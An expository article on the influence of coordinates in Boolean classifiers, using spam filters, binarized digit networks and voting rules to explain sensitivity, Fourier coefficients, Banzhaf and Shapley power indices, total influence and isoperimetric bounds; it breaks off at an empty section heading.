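# Influence of Coordinates in Boolean Classifiers, and What It Says About Robustness

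## Classifiers on bits and the ways their inputs can change

A Boolean classifier is a function that takes a string of n bits and answers yes or no. Programs that filter email, read cheques or recognise digits in black-and-white scans contain such functions, and their users have reason to ask how easily changing some of the bits flips an answer. One measure is the influence of a coordinate, which is the probability that flipping that one bit of a random input flips the answer. The idea comes from the analysis of Boolean functions, a branch of mathematics and theoretical computer science that also studies these functions as voting rules and circuits. According to O'Donnell's textbook *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2021), the field's methods suit problems in which the number of differing bits matters and which involve counting strings or picking them uniformly at random, as questions about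 flipped bits usually do.

### From a message or a picture to a string of bits

A simple spam filter records which words from a list occur in a message. Suppose the list is "prize", "transfer" and "meeting". The filter adds 1.15 to a score if "prize" occurs, adds 0.95 for "transfer", subtracts 1.05 for "meeting", and marks the message as spam if the score is at least 0.52. (The words are invented; the numbers come from an example neuron in Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020), *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*.) This filter can distinguish only eight kinds of message. Either "prize" or "transfer" is enough to mark a message as spam if "meeting" is absent, but both are needed if it is present. The filter therefore takes a majority vote of three bits, marking a message as spam exactly when at least two of these hold: "prize" occurs, "transfer" occurs, "meeting" does not occur.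 Naive Bayes and logistic regression, two common ways of building a filter from data, also produce a weighted sum and a threshold, but with a longer list of words.

Images are turned into strings of bits in much the same way. Systems that read text on cheques, licence plates and invoices typically convert an image to black and white pixels before classifying it, as Balkanski, Chase and colleagues (2020) note in *Adversarial Attacks on Binary Image Recognition Systems*. Shi and colleagues trained small neural networks to tell a handwritten 1 from a 2 in images of 16 by 16 black or white pixels. Every neuron in these networks compares a weighted sum with a threshold and outputs 0 or 1, so the whole network is a Boolean function of 256 bits.

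Researchers in this field usually write a bit as +1 or −1 instead of 0 or 1, and O'Donnell lets −1 stand for "true". With this convention, multiplying bits computes their logical "exclusive or", because the product is −1 exactly when an odd number of them are −1. In the spam filter, x1 = −1 means that "prize" occurs, x2 = −1 that "transfer" occurs, and x3 = −1 that "meeting" is absent. An answer of −1 means spam.

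### The cube

The eight possible three-bit inputs can be placed at the corners of a cube so that an edge joins two corners when their strings differ in exactly one bit. With n bits, the cube has n dimensions and 2^n corners, each with n neighbours. The Hamming distance between two strings is the number of positions where they differ, which equals the number of edges on the shortest path between them. A classifier assigns one of two labels to each corner, and its robustness at an input depends on how the labels are arranged around that corner.

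### Three ways to change an input

The smallest change is to flip one of the n coordinates, chosen at random, which moves the string along one edge to a neighbouring corner.

Noise at rate δ flips each bit independently with probability δ. O'Donnell's motivating example is an election in which every vote has the same small chance of being misrecorded. On average δn of the n bits flip, though the number varies. With 15 bits and δ = 0.1, the average is 1.5 flips, but about one string in five has no flips. At δ = 1/2, the new string carries no information about the old one.

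An adversary looks at the input before choosing which bits to flip, up to a budget of k. A spammer who can test drafts against the filter is in this position. The number of options grows quickly with k. On a picture of 256 pixels, up to two flips allow 32,896 different altered pictures, and the adversary needs only one that changes the answer. The adversary succeeds if k is at least the adversarial distance, which is the smallest number of flips that changes the answer at that input. To find this distance, Singh, Saeedi and Zhang (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Binary Neural Networks*, represent an attack on a black-and-white digit as a mask that marks the pixels to flip, and search for the smallest mask that changes the network's output. One sparse mask made a network classify a 2 as a 6.

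A classifier can change its answer without making a mistake. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, note that researchers have compared the new answer with three different things: the classifier's old answer, the true label of the original input, and the true label of the altered input. They prefer the last, because only a mismatch with that label guarantees a mistake. For example, a perfect classifier that reports whether a string contains an odd number of −1s changes its answer whenever one bit flips, and it is never wrong. The three comparisons agree when the classifier labels the original input correctly and the change is too small to alter the true label, as with a few stray pixels on a clearly written digit. Influence and noise sensitivity compare the new answer with the old one, so they measure how often decisions change, not whether the new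 decisions are worse.

### Five classifiers

A handful of simple classifiers cover most of the behaviour that matters, and 15 bits are enough to show them at work.

A dictator returns one of its input bits, f(x) = xi. A filter that flags a message if and only if it contains "prize" is a dictator. For an odd number of bits, majority returns the sign of x1 + x2 + … + xn. Parity multiplies all the bits, so it returns −1 when an odd number of them are −1. It is useful as a checksum but not as a voting rule, and O'Donnell (2008), in *Some Topics in Analysis of Boolean Functions*, doubts that any election has used it. AND returns −1 only when every bit is −1. Bun (2022), in *BLR Test, Influence*, describes this as an election that candidate −1 wins only if every voter wants it.

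The tribes classifier divides the bits into separate blocks of equal size, called tribes, and answers −1 if at least one block consists entirely of −1s. It is an OR of ANDs. A filter works this way if it flags any message containing every word on at least one of several short lists. For random inputs, long blocks make the answer nearly always +1, and short ones make it nearly always −1. O'Donnell uses blocks of about log n − log ln n bits (the outer logarithms are base 2), which makes the two answers roughly equally likely. With 15 bits, five blocks of three come close to this balance, since the chance that no block is all −1 is (7/8)^5, or about 51%.

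Dictator, majority and AND are linear threshold functions, which means that, like the spam filter, they output the sign of a weighted sum. No choice of weights produces parity or tribes, so a neural network needs more than one layer to compute either.

### Pivotal coordinates and sensitivity

Coordinate i is pivotal at the input x if flipping only xi changes the classifier's answer. The sensitivity at x, written s(f,x), is the number of pivotal coordinates there. This equals the number of neighbours of x on the cube where the classifier gives the other answer. For majority on three bits, the sensitivity is 0 at 000 and 111 and 2 at the other six inputs.

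| Input (x1, x2, x3) | Answer | Pivotal coordinates | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1, +1 | +1 | none | 0 |
| +1, +1, −1 | +1 | 1 and 2 | 2 |
| +1, −1, +1 | +1 | 1 and 3 | 2 |
| −1, +1, +1 | +1 | 2 and 3 | 2 |
| −1, −1, +1 | −1 | 1 and 2 | 2 |
| −1, +1, −1 | −1 | 1 and 3 | 2 |
| +1, −1, −1 | −1 | 2 and 3 | 2 |
| −1, −1, −1 | −1 | none | 0 |

When the majority function on three bits has a two-to-one split, flipping either of the two matching bits changes the output, but flipping the third does not. If all three bits agree, no single flip changes the output. Each coordinate is pivotal at four of the eight inputs, so its influence is 1/2.

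In the spam filter example, each row describes a kind of message. A message with "prize" but neither "transfer" nor "meeting" is the string (−1, +1, −1), and the filter flags it. Removing "prize" or adding "meeting" would let the message through. Adding "transfer" would make the vote unanimous, so the filter would still flag it.

The three kinds of change have different effects even in this small example. At (−1, +1, −1), a single random flip changes the answer with probability 2/3, noise at rate 0.1 changes it with probability 0.172, and an adversary with one flip can always change it. At (−1, −1, −1), no single flip changes the answer, so an adversary needs a budget of two. Noise at rate 0.1 changes it with probability 0.028, because at least two of the three bits must flip.

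With 15 bits, the five classifiers look very different from corner to corner:

| Classifier on 15 bits | Sensitivity at an input |
|---|---|
| Dictator | 1 at every input |
| Majority | 8 when the bits split 8 to 7 (39% of inputs), otherwise 0 |
| Parity | 15 at every input |
| AND | 15 at the all −1 input, 1 at the 15 inputs with a single +1, 0 at the remaining 32,752 |
| Tribes, five blocks of three | 3 if exactly one block is all −1, 0 if several are; if none is, the number of blocks with a single +1 |

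A sensitivity of 0 means only that no single flip changes the output. Majority on 15 bits has sensitivity 0 both when the bits split 9 to 6, where two flips can change the output, and when all 15 agree, where it takes eight.

### A classifier as a polynomial

Counting by hand is impractical beyond a few bits, so we use the Fourier expansion, which writes a classifier as an ordinary polynomial in its bits. Despite its name, it requires no waves or calculus.

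Start with the expression (1 + x1)/2. It equals 1 when x1 = +1 and 0 when x1 = −1, while (1 − x1)/2 does the reverse. Multiply one such factor for each coordinate and the product is a switch that equals 1 at a single corner of the cube and 0 at all the others. For example, (1 + x1)/2 · (1 + x2)/2 · (1 − x3)/2 picks out the corner (+1, +1, −1). To build 3-bit majority, take the eight switches, multiply each by majority's answer at its corner, and add them up. Nearly everything cancels, leaving

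Maj3(x) = (x1 + x2 + x3 − x1x2x3)/2.

At the corner (+1, +1, +1), the formula correctly gives (3 − 1)/2 = 1, and at (+1, +1, −1) it correctly gives (1 + 1)/2 = 1. The other corners follow by reordering the bits or reversing all the signs.

The same construction works for any classifier. Because xi² = 1, no variable ever needs a power above one, and so every term is a number times the product of some set S of the bits. Write that product as x_S (with the value 1 for the empty set) and its number, the Fourier coefficient, as f̂(S). Then

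f(x) = Σ f̂(S) · x_S, summed over all 2^n sets S,

and there is only one way to choose the coefficients. Each one also has a direct meaning. It is the average of f(x) · x_S over all inputs, which is the fraction of inputs where the classifier agrees with the parity of the bits in S, minus the fraction where it disagrees. Majority on three bits agrees with x1 at six corners out of eight, giving 6/8 − 2/8 = 1/2. It agrees with x1x2x3 only at the two unanimous corners, giving 2/8 − 6/8 = −1/2. With x1x2 it agrees exactly half the time, and the coefficient is 0. For a network on 256 pixels nobody could list all the coefficients, but because each is an average, random sampling can estimate any particular one.

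Parseval's identity states that the squares of the coefficients of a Boolean classifier add up to exactly 1:

Σ f̂(S)² = 1.

To see why, square the expansion and average over all inputs. The left side averages to 1, since f(x) is always +1 or −1. On the right, the product of two different terms x_S and x_T is again a product of one or more bits, which is +1 on half the inputs and −1 on the other half, so it averages to 0. Only the squared coefficients remain, so they sum to 1. For 3-bit majority, there are four of them, each equal to 1/4.

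Every classifier therefore has the same total squared weight, and classifiers differ in how they distribute it. The dictator puts all of it on a single bit, and parity puts all of it on the product of all n bits. AND on 15 bits puts almost all of it on the constant term, which equals 1 − 2^−14 because the classifier gives the same answer on 32,767 of the 32,768 inputs. Majority puts weight only on sets with an odd number of bits, because reversing every vote reverses the result. Tribes spreads its weight so widely that the share on sets of any one size goes to zero as n grows.

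### Uniform inputs, and a factor of 4

Every average above gives all 2^n corners equal weight, as if a fair coin had decided each bit. Real inputs are not like this, since words occur together and a uniformly random picture looks like static. The MIT OpenCourseWare notes on the subject call the assumption "of course, not realistic". O'Donnell defends it as a good basis for comparison in the absence of other information. It can matter a good deal in practice. For one of the digit networks that Shi and colleagues built, the average adversarial distance was 11.77 pixels over all possible pictures, but 4.47 over the pictures in the test set.

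The coding of the answers also matters, because many works use 0 and 1. The probability that a flip changes the answer is the same either way, but the formulas for it differ. If the answers are +1 and −1, a changed answer is a jump of 2, whose square is 4, so the influence of a coordinate is one quarter of the mean squared jump. *Characterizing short-term stability for Boolean networks over any distribution of transfer functions* (2014) uses this form. If the answers are 0 and 1, the jump is 1 and the influence is the mean squared jump itself. Recoding the answers as 0 and 1 also halves every Fourier coefficient except the constant one, which divides their squares by 4. Parseval's sum then equals the probability of the answer 1, which for 3-bit majority is 1/2. Some works, such as *On Boolean PCSPs with Polynomial Threshold Polymorphisms* (2025), also let the input bits favour one value,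 which introduces a further factor that depends on the bias.

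## The influence of one coordinate

Sensitivity fixes an input and counts the coordinates that are pivotal there. Influence fixes a coordinate and gives the share of inputs at which it is pivotal. Write x^(⊕i) for the string x with bit i flipped. If x is a uniformly random string of n bits, the influence of coordinate i on the classifier f is

Inf_i[f] = Pr[f(x) ≠ f(x^(⊕i))].

The influence of bit i is 0 if flipping it never changes the answer and 1 if it always does. Whether bit i is pivotal depends only on the other n − 1 bits, since a flip moves between the same two strings in either direction. The influence can therefore be calculated by hand as the probability that the answer depends on bit i when the other bits are set at random. For majority on three bits, a bit is pivotal when the other two disagree. This happens half the time, so the influence is 1/2, which matches the count from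 the earlier table.

### Four ways to read the number

Flipping bit i moves an input along an edge of the cube, and there are 2^(n−1) edges in direction i. An edge crosses the decision boundary if the classifier gives different answers at its two ends. Coordinate i is pivotal at both ends of every direction-i edge that crosses the boundary and at no other inputs, so the share of inputs where it is pivotal equals the share of direction-i edges that cross. For 3-bit majority, two of the four edges in each direction cross. Each crossing edge has one end classified +1 and the other −1, so the inputs where coordinate i is pivotal are always split equally between the two answers, even if the classifier rarely gives one of them.

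The third reading resembles calculus. The discrete derivative of f in direction i is

D_i f(x) = [f(x with bit i set to +1) − f(x with bit i set to −1)] / 2.

For a classifier, the discrete derivative in coordinate i can only be 0, +1 or −1, and it is 0 exactly when i is not pivotal. Its square is therefore 1 at pivotal inputs and 0 elsewhere, so the average of the square is the influence. O'Donnell defines influence as this mean square when f returns a real number, such as the score a filter computes before it applies its threshold.

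The derivative also leads to the Fourier coefficients. Put f(x) = Σ f̂(S) · x_S into the definition of D_i f. A term without x_i is the same in both halves and cancels. A term with x_i changes sign between the halves, so half the difference is the same term with x_i removed:

D_i f(x) = Σ f̂(S) · x_(S without i), summed over the sets S that contain i.

Now square this and average over all inputs. The products of different terms average to 0, just as in the proof of Parseval's identity, and only the squared coefficients survive:

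Inf_i[f] = Σ f̂(S)², summed over the sets S that contain i.

For 3-bit majority, the derivative in direction 1 is (1 − x2x3)/2, which is 1 when the other two bits differ and 0 when they agree. The only sets containing coordinate 1 with nonzero coefficients are {1} and {1, 2, 3}. Their coefficients are 1/2 and −1/2, and the squares add up to 1/2 again.

### Influence and correlation

A classifier is monotone if changing a bit from −1 to +1 never changes the answer from +1 to −1. Dictator, majority, AND and tribes are all monotone. The derivative of a monotone classifier is never −1, so it equals its own square, and the influence is simply the average of the derivative. The average of a polynomial in random bits is its constant term, and the constant term of D_i f is f̂({i}). For a monotone classifier, therefore,

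Inf_i[f] = f̂({i}).

Influence and correlation are the same number here, because that coefficient measures how much more often the answer agrees with bit i than disagrees with it. The same is true of every linear threshold function, except that the correlation is negative when the bit has a negative weight, since such a bit pushes the answer the other way. Someone with only a record of random inputs and answers can therefore work out the influences of such a classifier without flipping any bits.

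For parity, every coordinate has influence 1, because flipping any bit always changes the answer. Yet for n ≥ 2, the answer agrees with any given bit on exactly half the inputs, so every single-bit coefficient is 0. The derivative in direction i is the product of the other bits, which is +1 on half the inputs and −1 on the other half, so its average is 0 and its mean square is 1. Mittal's *Basic concepts in Fourier analysis* points out that bit i has the same influence in parity as in a dictator, so it calls influence an imperfect measure of a bit's impact. For robustness, though, the equal influence is correct, because both classifiers change their answer every time bit i alone flips.

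More ordinary classifiers do the same thing to a smaller degree. Suppose a filter's first bit records which of two languages a message is in, and the filter checks one word for the first language and another for the second. This is a small case of the address function, in which some bits determine which other bit the function returns. Boolean Zoo's *Influence* uses the address function to motivate the definition of influence. Flipping the language bit changes the answer whenever the two word bits differ, so its influence is 1/2. Its correlation with the answer is 0, because knowing the language alone doesn't help predict the answer. Each word bit has influence 1/2 and correlation 1/2.

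In general, the absolute value of the single-bit coefficient is at most the influence. A bit that is strongly correlated with the answer therefore has a large influence, but a bit with zero correlation can have a small or large one.

### The five classifiers

| Classifier | Influence of each coordinate | 15 bits | 1,001 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator | 1 for its own bit, 0 for the rest | 1 or 0 | 1 or 0 |
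| Majority | chance that the other n − 1 bits split evenly | 0.209 | 0.0252 |
| Parity | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AND | 2^(1−n) | 0.00006 | about 10^−301 |
| Tribes, s blocks of w bits | 2^(1−w) · (1 − 2^−w)^(s−1) | 0.147 | 0.0051 |

In majority on 15 bits, flipping one bit changes the result only when the other 14 split seven to seven, which happens in 3,432 of their 16,384 settings. For large n, the chance of an even split is close to √(2/(πn)), or about 0.8/√n, so using a hundred times as many bits reduces each bit's influence to about a tenth.

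In a tribes classifier, a bit is pivotal when the other bits in its block are all −1 and no other block is all −1. With five blocks of three bits, this happens with probability 1/4 · (7/8)^4. The classifier in the last column has 143 blocks of seven bits and outputs +1 on about a third of inputs. Each of its bits has a fifth of the influence it would have under majority. In a balanced tribes classifier, each bit's influence is of order log n / n (Cherniavsky and Rudra, 2005, *More on the influence of variables on boolean functions*), which shrinks much faster than 1/√n.

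In a monotone classifier that treats all n coordinates alike, each bit has influence at most 1/√n. This is because the n single-bit Fourier coefficients all equal the common influence of the bits, and by Parseval their squares add up to at most 1. For 15 bits the limit is 0.258, and majority comes fairly close to it. The limit does not apply to parity, which also treats its bits alike but is not monotone.

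AND has tiny influences mostly because it nearly always gives the same answer, so they are weak evidence that it is a stable classifier. For any coordinate, each pivotal pair of inputs contains a different input with the rarer answer, so the coordinate's influence is at most twice the probability of that answer. AND meets this limit exactly, because flipping any coordinate of its one input with the answer −1 changes the answer.

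*Voting Power Measurement* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2004) describes a remedy for this from the sociologist James Coleman's 1971 work on voting. Coleman measured how often a voter is pivotal when a proposal passes and, separately, how often when it fails. The influence is the harmonic mean of the two measures. For AND on 15 bits, the measures are 1 and 1/32,767, and their harmonic mean is 1/16,384. Similarly, if a filter flags one message in ten thousand, none of its influences can exceed 0.0002, even if removing any one of several words would undo every flag.

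### From voting power to coin flipping

Influence began as a measure of voting power, which the geneticist Lionel Penrose proposed in 1946 with the newly founded United Nations in mind. According to Felsenthal and Machover, he measured a voter's power by how far the chance of being on the winning side exceeds one half, if everyone else votes at random. In 1952 he doubled this figure, which in the notation used here gives 2 · Pr[f(x) = xi] − 1, the single-bit coefficient f̂({i}). Penrose also stated, without proof, that his 1946 figure was half the chance of casting a decisive vote. This is the formula for monotone classifiers, which no one wrote in Fourier terms until decades later.

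He concluded from the 1/√n behaviour of majority that delegates should have power in proportion to the square root of their electorates. A citizen's say over their country's delegate is proportional to one over the square root of the number of voters, so this rule would even out the difference between large and small countries.

Few people noticed the measure, and the lawyer John Banzhaf reinvented it in 1965 by counting the combinations of votes in which a legislator could change the result. It is now usually called the Banzhaf index. At first he denied making any assumption about how likely each combination was, and Felsenthal and Machover object that he then had no reason to count them all equally. *One Man, 3.312 Votes* (Banzhaf, 1968) does assume that all combinations are equally likely in advance, and defines power as the fraction in which a voter can change the result. The title refers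 to his estimate that a New York voter had 3.312 times the power of a citizen elsewhere in the country to affect a presidential election. He added that this was the power built into the rules, which may differ from anyone's actual chance of deciding a particular election. Likewise, a coordinate's influence under uniform inputs may differ from its chance of changing a classifier's output on real inputs.

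The idea entered computer science through a problem in which several computers want to agree on a random bit and one of them may cheat. Each computer announces a random bit, and a fixed function f combines them. A cheat that waits until the others have announced can choose the outcome exactly when its coordinate is pivotal. If it wants the outcome −1, it raises the probability of −1 by half its influence. With 15 participants, one cheat can raise this probability from 50% to 60.5% under majority, and from 48.7% to 56.0% under tribes. If f is a dictator and the cheat holds the deciding coordinate, it always gets the outcome it wants.

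Ben-Or and Linial (1985), in *Collective Coin Flipping, Robust Voting Schemes and Minima of Banzhaf Values*, found functions that keep this advantage significantly smaller than majority does. O'Donnell credits them with introducing the tribes function. Ben-Or and Linial also extended influence to groups of coordinates. Biswas and Sarkar (2021), in *Influence of a Set of Variables on a Boolean Function*, count four competing definitions of group influence that agree for a single coordinate.

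### Weights

Banzhaf's best-known target was the board of Nassau County in New York State, and he sued over its voting system. The board's six members had 31, 31, 28, 21, 2 and 2 votes, and a proposal needed 58 of the 115. Any two of the three largest members have at least 59 votes between them, while one of the three together with all the smaller members has at most 56. The board's decision was therefore always the majority vote of the three largest. Each of them had influence 1/2, and the other three had none, including the member with 21 votes.

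In a linear classifier too, a coordinate with a small weight can have as much influence as one with a large weight. An example is the sign of 100x1 + 99x2 + 2x3. If the first two bits agree, they determine the sign. If they disagree, their terms sum to +1 or −1, and the third term, ±2, determines it. The classifier is therefore 3-bit majority, and all three coordinates have influence 1/2, although the first weight is fifty times the third.

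Influence depends only on a classifier's answers, and many sets of weights give the same answers. Within one linear threshold function, a bit with a larger weight (ignoring its sign) never has less influence than a bit with a smaller one, but the weights do not show how much more influence it has, or whether it has any at all. Influence also depends on the threshold. Majority and AND on 15 bits can both use the same 15 equal weights with different thresholds, yet each bit's influence is 0.209 in majority and 0.00006 in AND.

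### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik published a rival measure of voting power in 1954. In their measure, the voters join the "yes" side one at a time in a random order, and the voter whose arrival first makes the side large enough to win gets the credit. A voter's Shapley value is the share of orders in which that voter gets the credit, so the voters' values add up to 1.

This is a serious drawback for robustness. Majority, AND and tribes on 15 bits all give every coordinate a Shapley value of 1/15, because the coordinates are interchangeable and the total is fixed. Felsenthal and Machover make the same complaint about committees: a member surely has a different amount of power under unanimity than under majority rule, yet the Shapley–Shubik index is the same for both. They trace the difference between this index and the Penrose–Banzhaf measure to what each was meant to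 measure. Penrose and Banzhaf wanted a voter's effect on the outcome, whereas Shapley and Shubik wanted a voter's expected share of a prize.

For monotone classifiers, influence and the Shapley value differ only in how they draw the other bits. *Boolean PCSPs through the lens of Fourier Analysis* (2026) defines the Shapley value as influence under a special distribution of inputs. In a random order, the number of voters who arrive before voter i, and so the number of −1s among the other bits, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to n − 1. With fair coins, usually about half of the other bits are −1. For majority on 15 bits, flipping one bit changes the output when the other 14 contain exactly seven −1s, which has probability 0.209 under coin flips and 1/15 under random orders. For AND on 15 bits, it changes the output when the other 14 are all −1, which has probability 1/16,384 under coin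 flips and 1/15 under random orders.

The proportions between coordinates can change too. Suppose a filter flags a message if it contains "prize" and at least one of "transfer" and "refund". The influences of these words are 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4, but their Shapley values are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. In *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index*, Dubey and Shapley call the two indices comparable but not equivalent.

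Dividing influences by their sum, so that they too add up to 1, reintroduces the drawback. Felsenthal and Machover give an example that carries over to filters. A filter flags a message only if it contains all of three words, so each word has influence 1/4, a third of the total. Its owner then adds a fourth word and flags messages that contain at least three of the four. The influence of each original word rises to 3/8, but its share of the total falls to a quarter. Judged by its share, each word would seem to matter less, even though flipping it now changes the answer more often.

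### One decision, and one training example

Influence is an average over inputs, so it can be a poor guide to any particular decision. Each coordinate of majority on 15 bits has influence 0.209, yet none is pivotal after a 9-to-6 split. The coordinates of AND on 15 bits have influence of only 0.00006, but all of them are pivotal at the all −1 input. A coordinate can also be a reason for the answer without being pivotal. When three voters are unanimous, none of them is pivotal, but their votes plainly explain the result. O'Donnell calls a coordinate "relevant" if its influence is above 0, which means only that it is pivotal on at least one input.

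Because of its name, the influence of a coordinate is also easy to confuse with influence functions, a tool from statistics that machine-learning researchers use to trace a model's behaviour back to its training data. An influence function estimates how a trained model's prediction would change if one training example were given slightly more weight or removed. For a spam filter, it might identify an old message whose label made the filter more likely to flag messages containing "prize". The influence of the coordinate "prize" is how often adding or removing the word changes the finished filter's verdict.

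## Total influence and the classifiers that have much or little of it

A classifier on n bits has n influences, one for each coordinate. Their sum is the total influence:

I[f] = Inf_1[f] + Inf_2[f] + … + Inf_n[f].

The sum ranges from 0, for a classifier that always gives the same answer, to n, for parity and its negation. It can exceed 1, so it is not a probability, but dividing it by n gives the probability that flipping one randomly chosen coordinate of a random input changes the answer.

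### Average sensitivity

Total influence equals the average sensitivity over all inputs. The proof uses a table with a row for each of the 2^n inputs and a column for each coordinate, with a 1 wherever the coordinate is pivotal at the input and a 0 elsewhere. The average of column i is Inf_i[f], and row x contains s(f,x) ones. Adding the column averages gives the number of ones divided by 2^n, and so does averaging the row totals. Minzer (2021), in *Topics in Combinatorics*, gives the same proof using random variables. For 3-bit majority, the table has 12 ones in eight rows, so the average sensitivity is 3/2, which is the sum of three influences of 1/2.

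Total influence also measures the size of the decision boundary. Each crossing edge puts a 1 in the table for each of its two ends, so I[f] is the number of crossing edges divided by 2^(n−1). According to O'Donnell, combinatorialists had long studied this boundary under other names, and in 1976 Karpovsky proposed total influence as a measure of how hard a function is to compute.

For monotone classifiers, total influence also measures how quickly the answer shifts when the inputs drift. Suppose each bit is +1 with probability p instead of 1/2. The Russo–Margulis lemma, which Minzer proves, states that as p rises, the probability of the answer +1 rises at a rate equal to the total influence at that p. A tiny increase in p turns an occasional −1 into a +1, almost never two at once, and this changes the answer exactly when the coordinate is pivotal. Majority on 15 bits has total influence 3.14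 at p = 1/2, so raising p from 50% to 51% raises the chance of +1 from 50% to about 53.1%. With 1,001 bits, the same drift raises it to about 74%.

### Average degree

The influence of coordinate i is the sum of the squared Fourier coefficients of the sets that contain i. If these sums are added over all coordinates, the square belonging to a set S turns up once for each of its members, which makes |S| times in all. Therefore

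I[f] = Σ |S| · f̂(S)², summed over all sets S.

By Parseval's identity, the squared Fourier coefficients add up to 1, so they can serve as probabilities for drawing a random set S. The expected size of S is then I[f]. Since the size of S is the degree of the term x_S, total influence is the average degree of the terms in the classifier's polynomial, weighted by their squared coefficients. For example, 3-bit majority has weight 3/4 on single bits and 1/4 on the product of all three, so its total influence is 3/4 · 1 + 1/4 · 3 = 3/2.

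The average degree can be much lower than the degree. The polynomial for majority on 15 bits has degree 15 because it includes the product of all 15 bits, but that term has only about 4% of the weight, and the average degree is 3.14.

The sensitivity at a random input and the size of a randomly drawn set have the same average, and one of O'Donnell's exercises extends this to their squares. The averages of their cubes can differ. For 3-bit majority, the average cube is 6 for the sensitivity and 7.5 for the size of the set.

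| Classifier | Total influence | 15 bits | 1,001 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | n/2^(n−1) | 0.0009 | about 10^−298 |
| Dictator | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tribes | about ln n if balanced | 2.20 | 5.14 |
| Majority | about √(2n/π) | 3.14 | 25.3 |
| Parity | n | 15 | 1,001 |

*Talagrand inequality at second order and application to Boolean analysis* (2018) gives each coordinate of a balanced tribes classifier an influence of ln n / n, up to a factor that tends slowly to 1, so the total influence is about ln n. On 15 bits, the total is 2.20, while ln n is 2.71.

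If a fair coin toss sets the label of each input, the classifier's expected total influence is n/2, or 7.5 for 15 bits, because the two ends of any edge have different labels with probability 1/2. Of the five examples, only parity has a higher total influence.

### How little a classifier can have

Any classifier that gives both answers has some total influence. Its variance is 1 − f̂(∅)², which by Parseval is the sum of the squared coefficients of all the nonempty sets. In the formula for I[f], each of these squares has a factor |S|, which is at least 1. Hence

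I[f] ≥ Var[f].

A classifier's total influence is at least the variance of its ±1 output, by Poincaré's inequality. If the rarer answer has probability α, the variance is 4α(1 − α), so a balanced classifier has total influence at least 1.

Only a few classifiers reach this limit. All their weight must be on the constant term and on single bits, so flipping bit i changes the polynomial's value by ±2f̂({i}). Since the value must remain +1 or −1, f̂({i}) is 0, 1 or −1, and by Parseval's identity at most one of these coefficients is nonzero. The classifier is therefore a dictator, the negation of a dictator, or constant.

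Some symmetries raise the lower bound on total influence. If a classifier gives every black-and-white picture the same answer as its photographic negative, all its Fourier weight is on sets of even size. Total influence multiplies each set's weight by the set's size, which is at least 2 for every nonempty set of even size, so I[f] ≥ 2 Var[f].

Poincaré's inequality is weak when one answer is rare. For AND on 15 bits the variance is 0.00012, while the total influence is 0.00092. The edge-isoperimetric inequality does better:

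I[f] ≥ 2α log2(1/α).

The edge-isoperimetric inequality comes from the problem of finding which sets of m corners of the cube have the fewest edges leading out of them. Harper, Lindsey, Bernstein and Hart solved this problem, as Ellis, Keller and Lifshitz (2016) recount in *On the Structure of Subsets of the Discrete Cube*. *Influential coalitions for Boolean Functions* (2014) gives the convenient form above. The Poincaré and edge-isoperimetric inequalities give the same bound at α = 1/2, but at α = 1/1,024 Poincaré gives 0.0039 and the edge-isoperimetric inequality gives 0.0195.

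The proof is an induction on the number of bits. Let A be the set of inputs with the rarer answer, and cut the cube in half according to the last bit. Let a and b be the fractions of the two halves that belong to A, with a ≤ b, so that α = (a + b)/2. The last bit has influence at least b − a, because at least that share of the fuller half's inputs are in A while their partners in the other half are not. Every other bit's influence is the average of its influences within the two halves. If the inequality holds in each half, then

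I[f] ≥ a log2(1/a) + b log2(1/b) + (b − a).

The emptier half's share of A is p = a/(a + b). Some algebra shows that the right-hand side exceeds 2α log2(1/α) by (a + b) · (H(p) − 2p), where H(p) = p log2(1/p) + (1 − p) log2(1/(1 − p)) is the entropy of a coin with bias p. H is concave and equals 2p at p = 0 and p = 1/2, so H(p) ≥ 2p between these points and the excess is never negative.

The excess vanishes only at p = 0 and p = 1/2, where A lies entirely in one half or is split evenly between them. Every cut of a subcube is one of these two cases. A subcube is the set of inputs on which k chosen bits have fixed values, so a classifier that accepts exactly those inputs is an AND of k bits, some possibly negated. It has α = 2^−k, and each of the k bits has influence 2^(1−k), so the total influence is k · 2^(1−k) = 2α log2(1/α).

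The inequality limits how robust a classifier can be on inputs with the rarer answer. Each crossing edge has one end among these inputs, so their average sensitivity is I[f]/(2α), which is at least log2(1/α). If a filter flags one in 1,024 of all possible inputs, the flagged inputs have at least ten pivotal coordinates on average, whatever rule the filter uses. This average counts all flagged strings equally, not only the spam that people actually send.

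A classifier whose total influence is near the minimum must be close to one that attains it. Ellis and colleagues proved that if a set has l more boundary edges than the minimum for its size, adding or removing at most C · l inputs turns it into a set that attains the minimum, where C is the same for every n. They conjecture that C = 2 is enough. Friedgut, Kalai and Naor had earlier proved a slightly different form of this result for balanced classifiers, showing that one with total influence at most 1 + ε agrees with a dictator or its negation on all but a fraction of order ε of the inputs. Friedgut also proved that a classifier is close to a junta if its total influence is merely bounded.

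### Majority has the most among linear classifiers

The influences of a monotone classifier on n bits are its single-bit coefficients f̂({i}), whose squares add up to at most 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of the influences, which is the total influence, is at most √n.

Going back to what the coefficients mean gives the exact maximum. Since f̂({i}) is the average of f(x) · x_i, the total influence of a monotone classifier is the average of

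f(x) · (x1 + x2 + … + xn).

Because f(x) is +1 or −1, this product is never larger than |x1 + x2 + … + xn|. For odd n, the two are equal on every input exactly when f is majority, which outputs the sign of the sum. Majority therefore has the largest total influence of all monotone classifiers on n bits.

The same holds for linear threshold functions. If some weights are negative, replacing x_i by −x_i for each of them gives a monotone classifier with the same influences, because relabelling bits doesn't change the share of inputs at which each one is pivotal. Each bit of majority has influence about √(2/(πn)), so the maximum total influence is about √(2n/π). Bun (2022), in *Central Limit Theorem and Majority*, derives the same figure from the normal approximation to the sum of n random signs for large n.

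A linear spam filter with 10,000 words has an average sensitivity of at most about 80, whatever its weights, so flipping one random word in a random input changes the verdict at most about 0.8% of the time. A filter whose verdict on each input was set by a coin toss would have an average sensitivity near 5,000. Majority is the least stable linear classifier by this measure, but it is still very stable compared with classifiers in general.

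### Polynomials of higher degree

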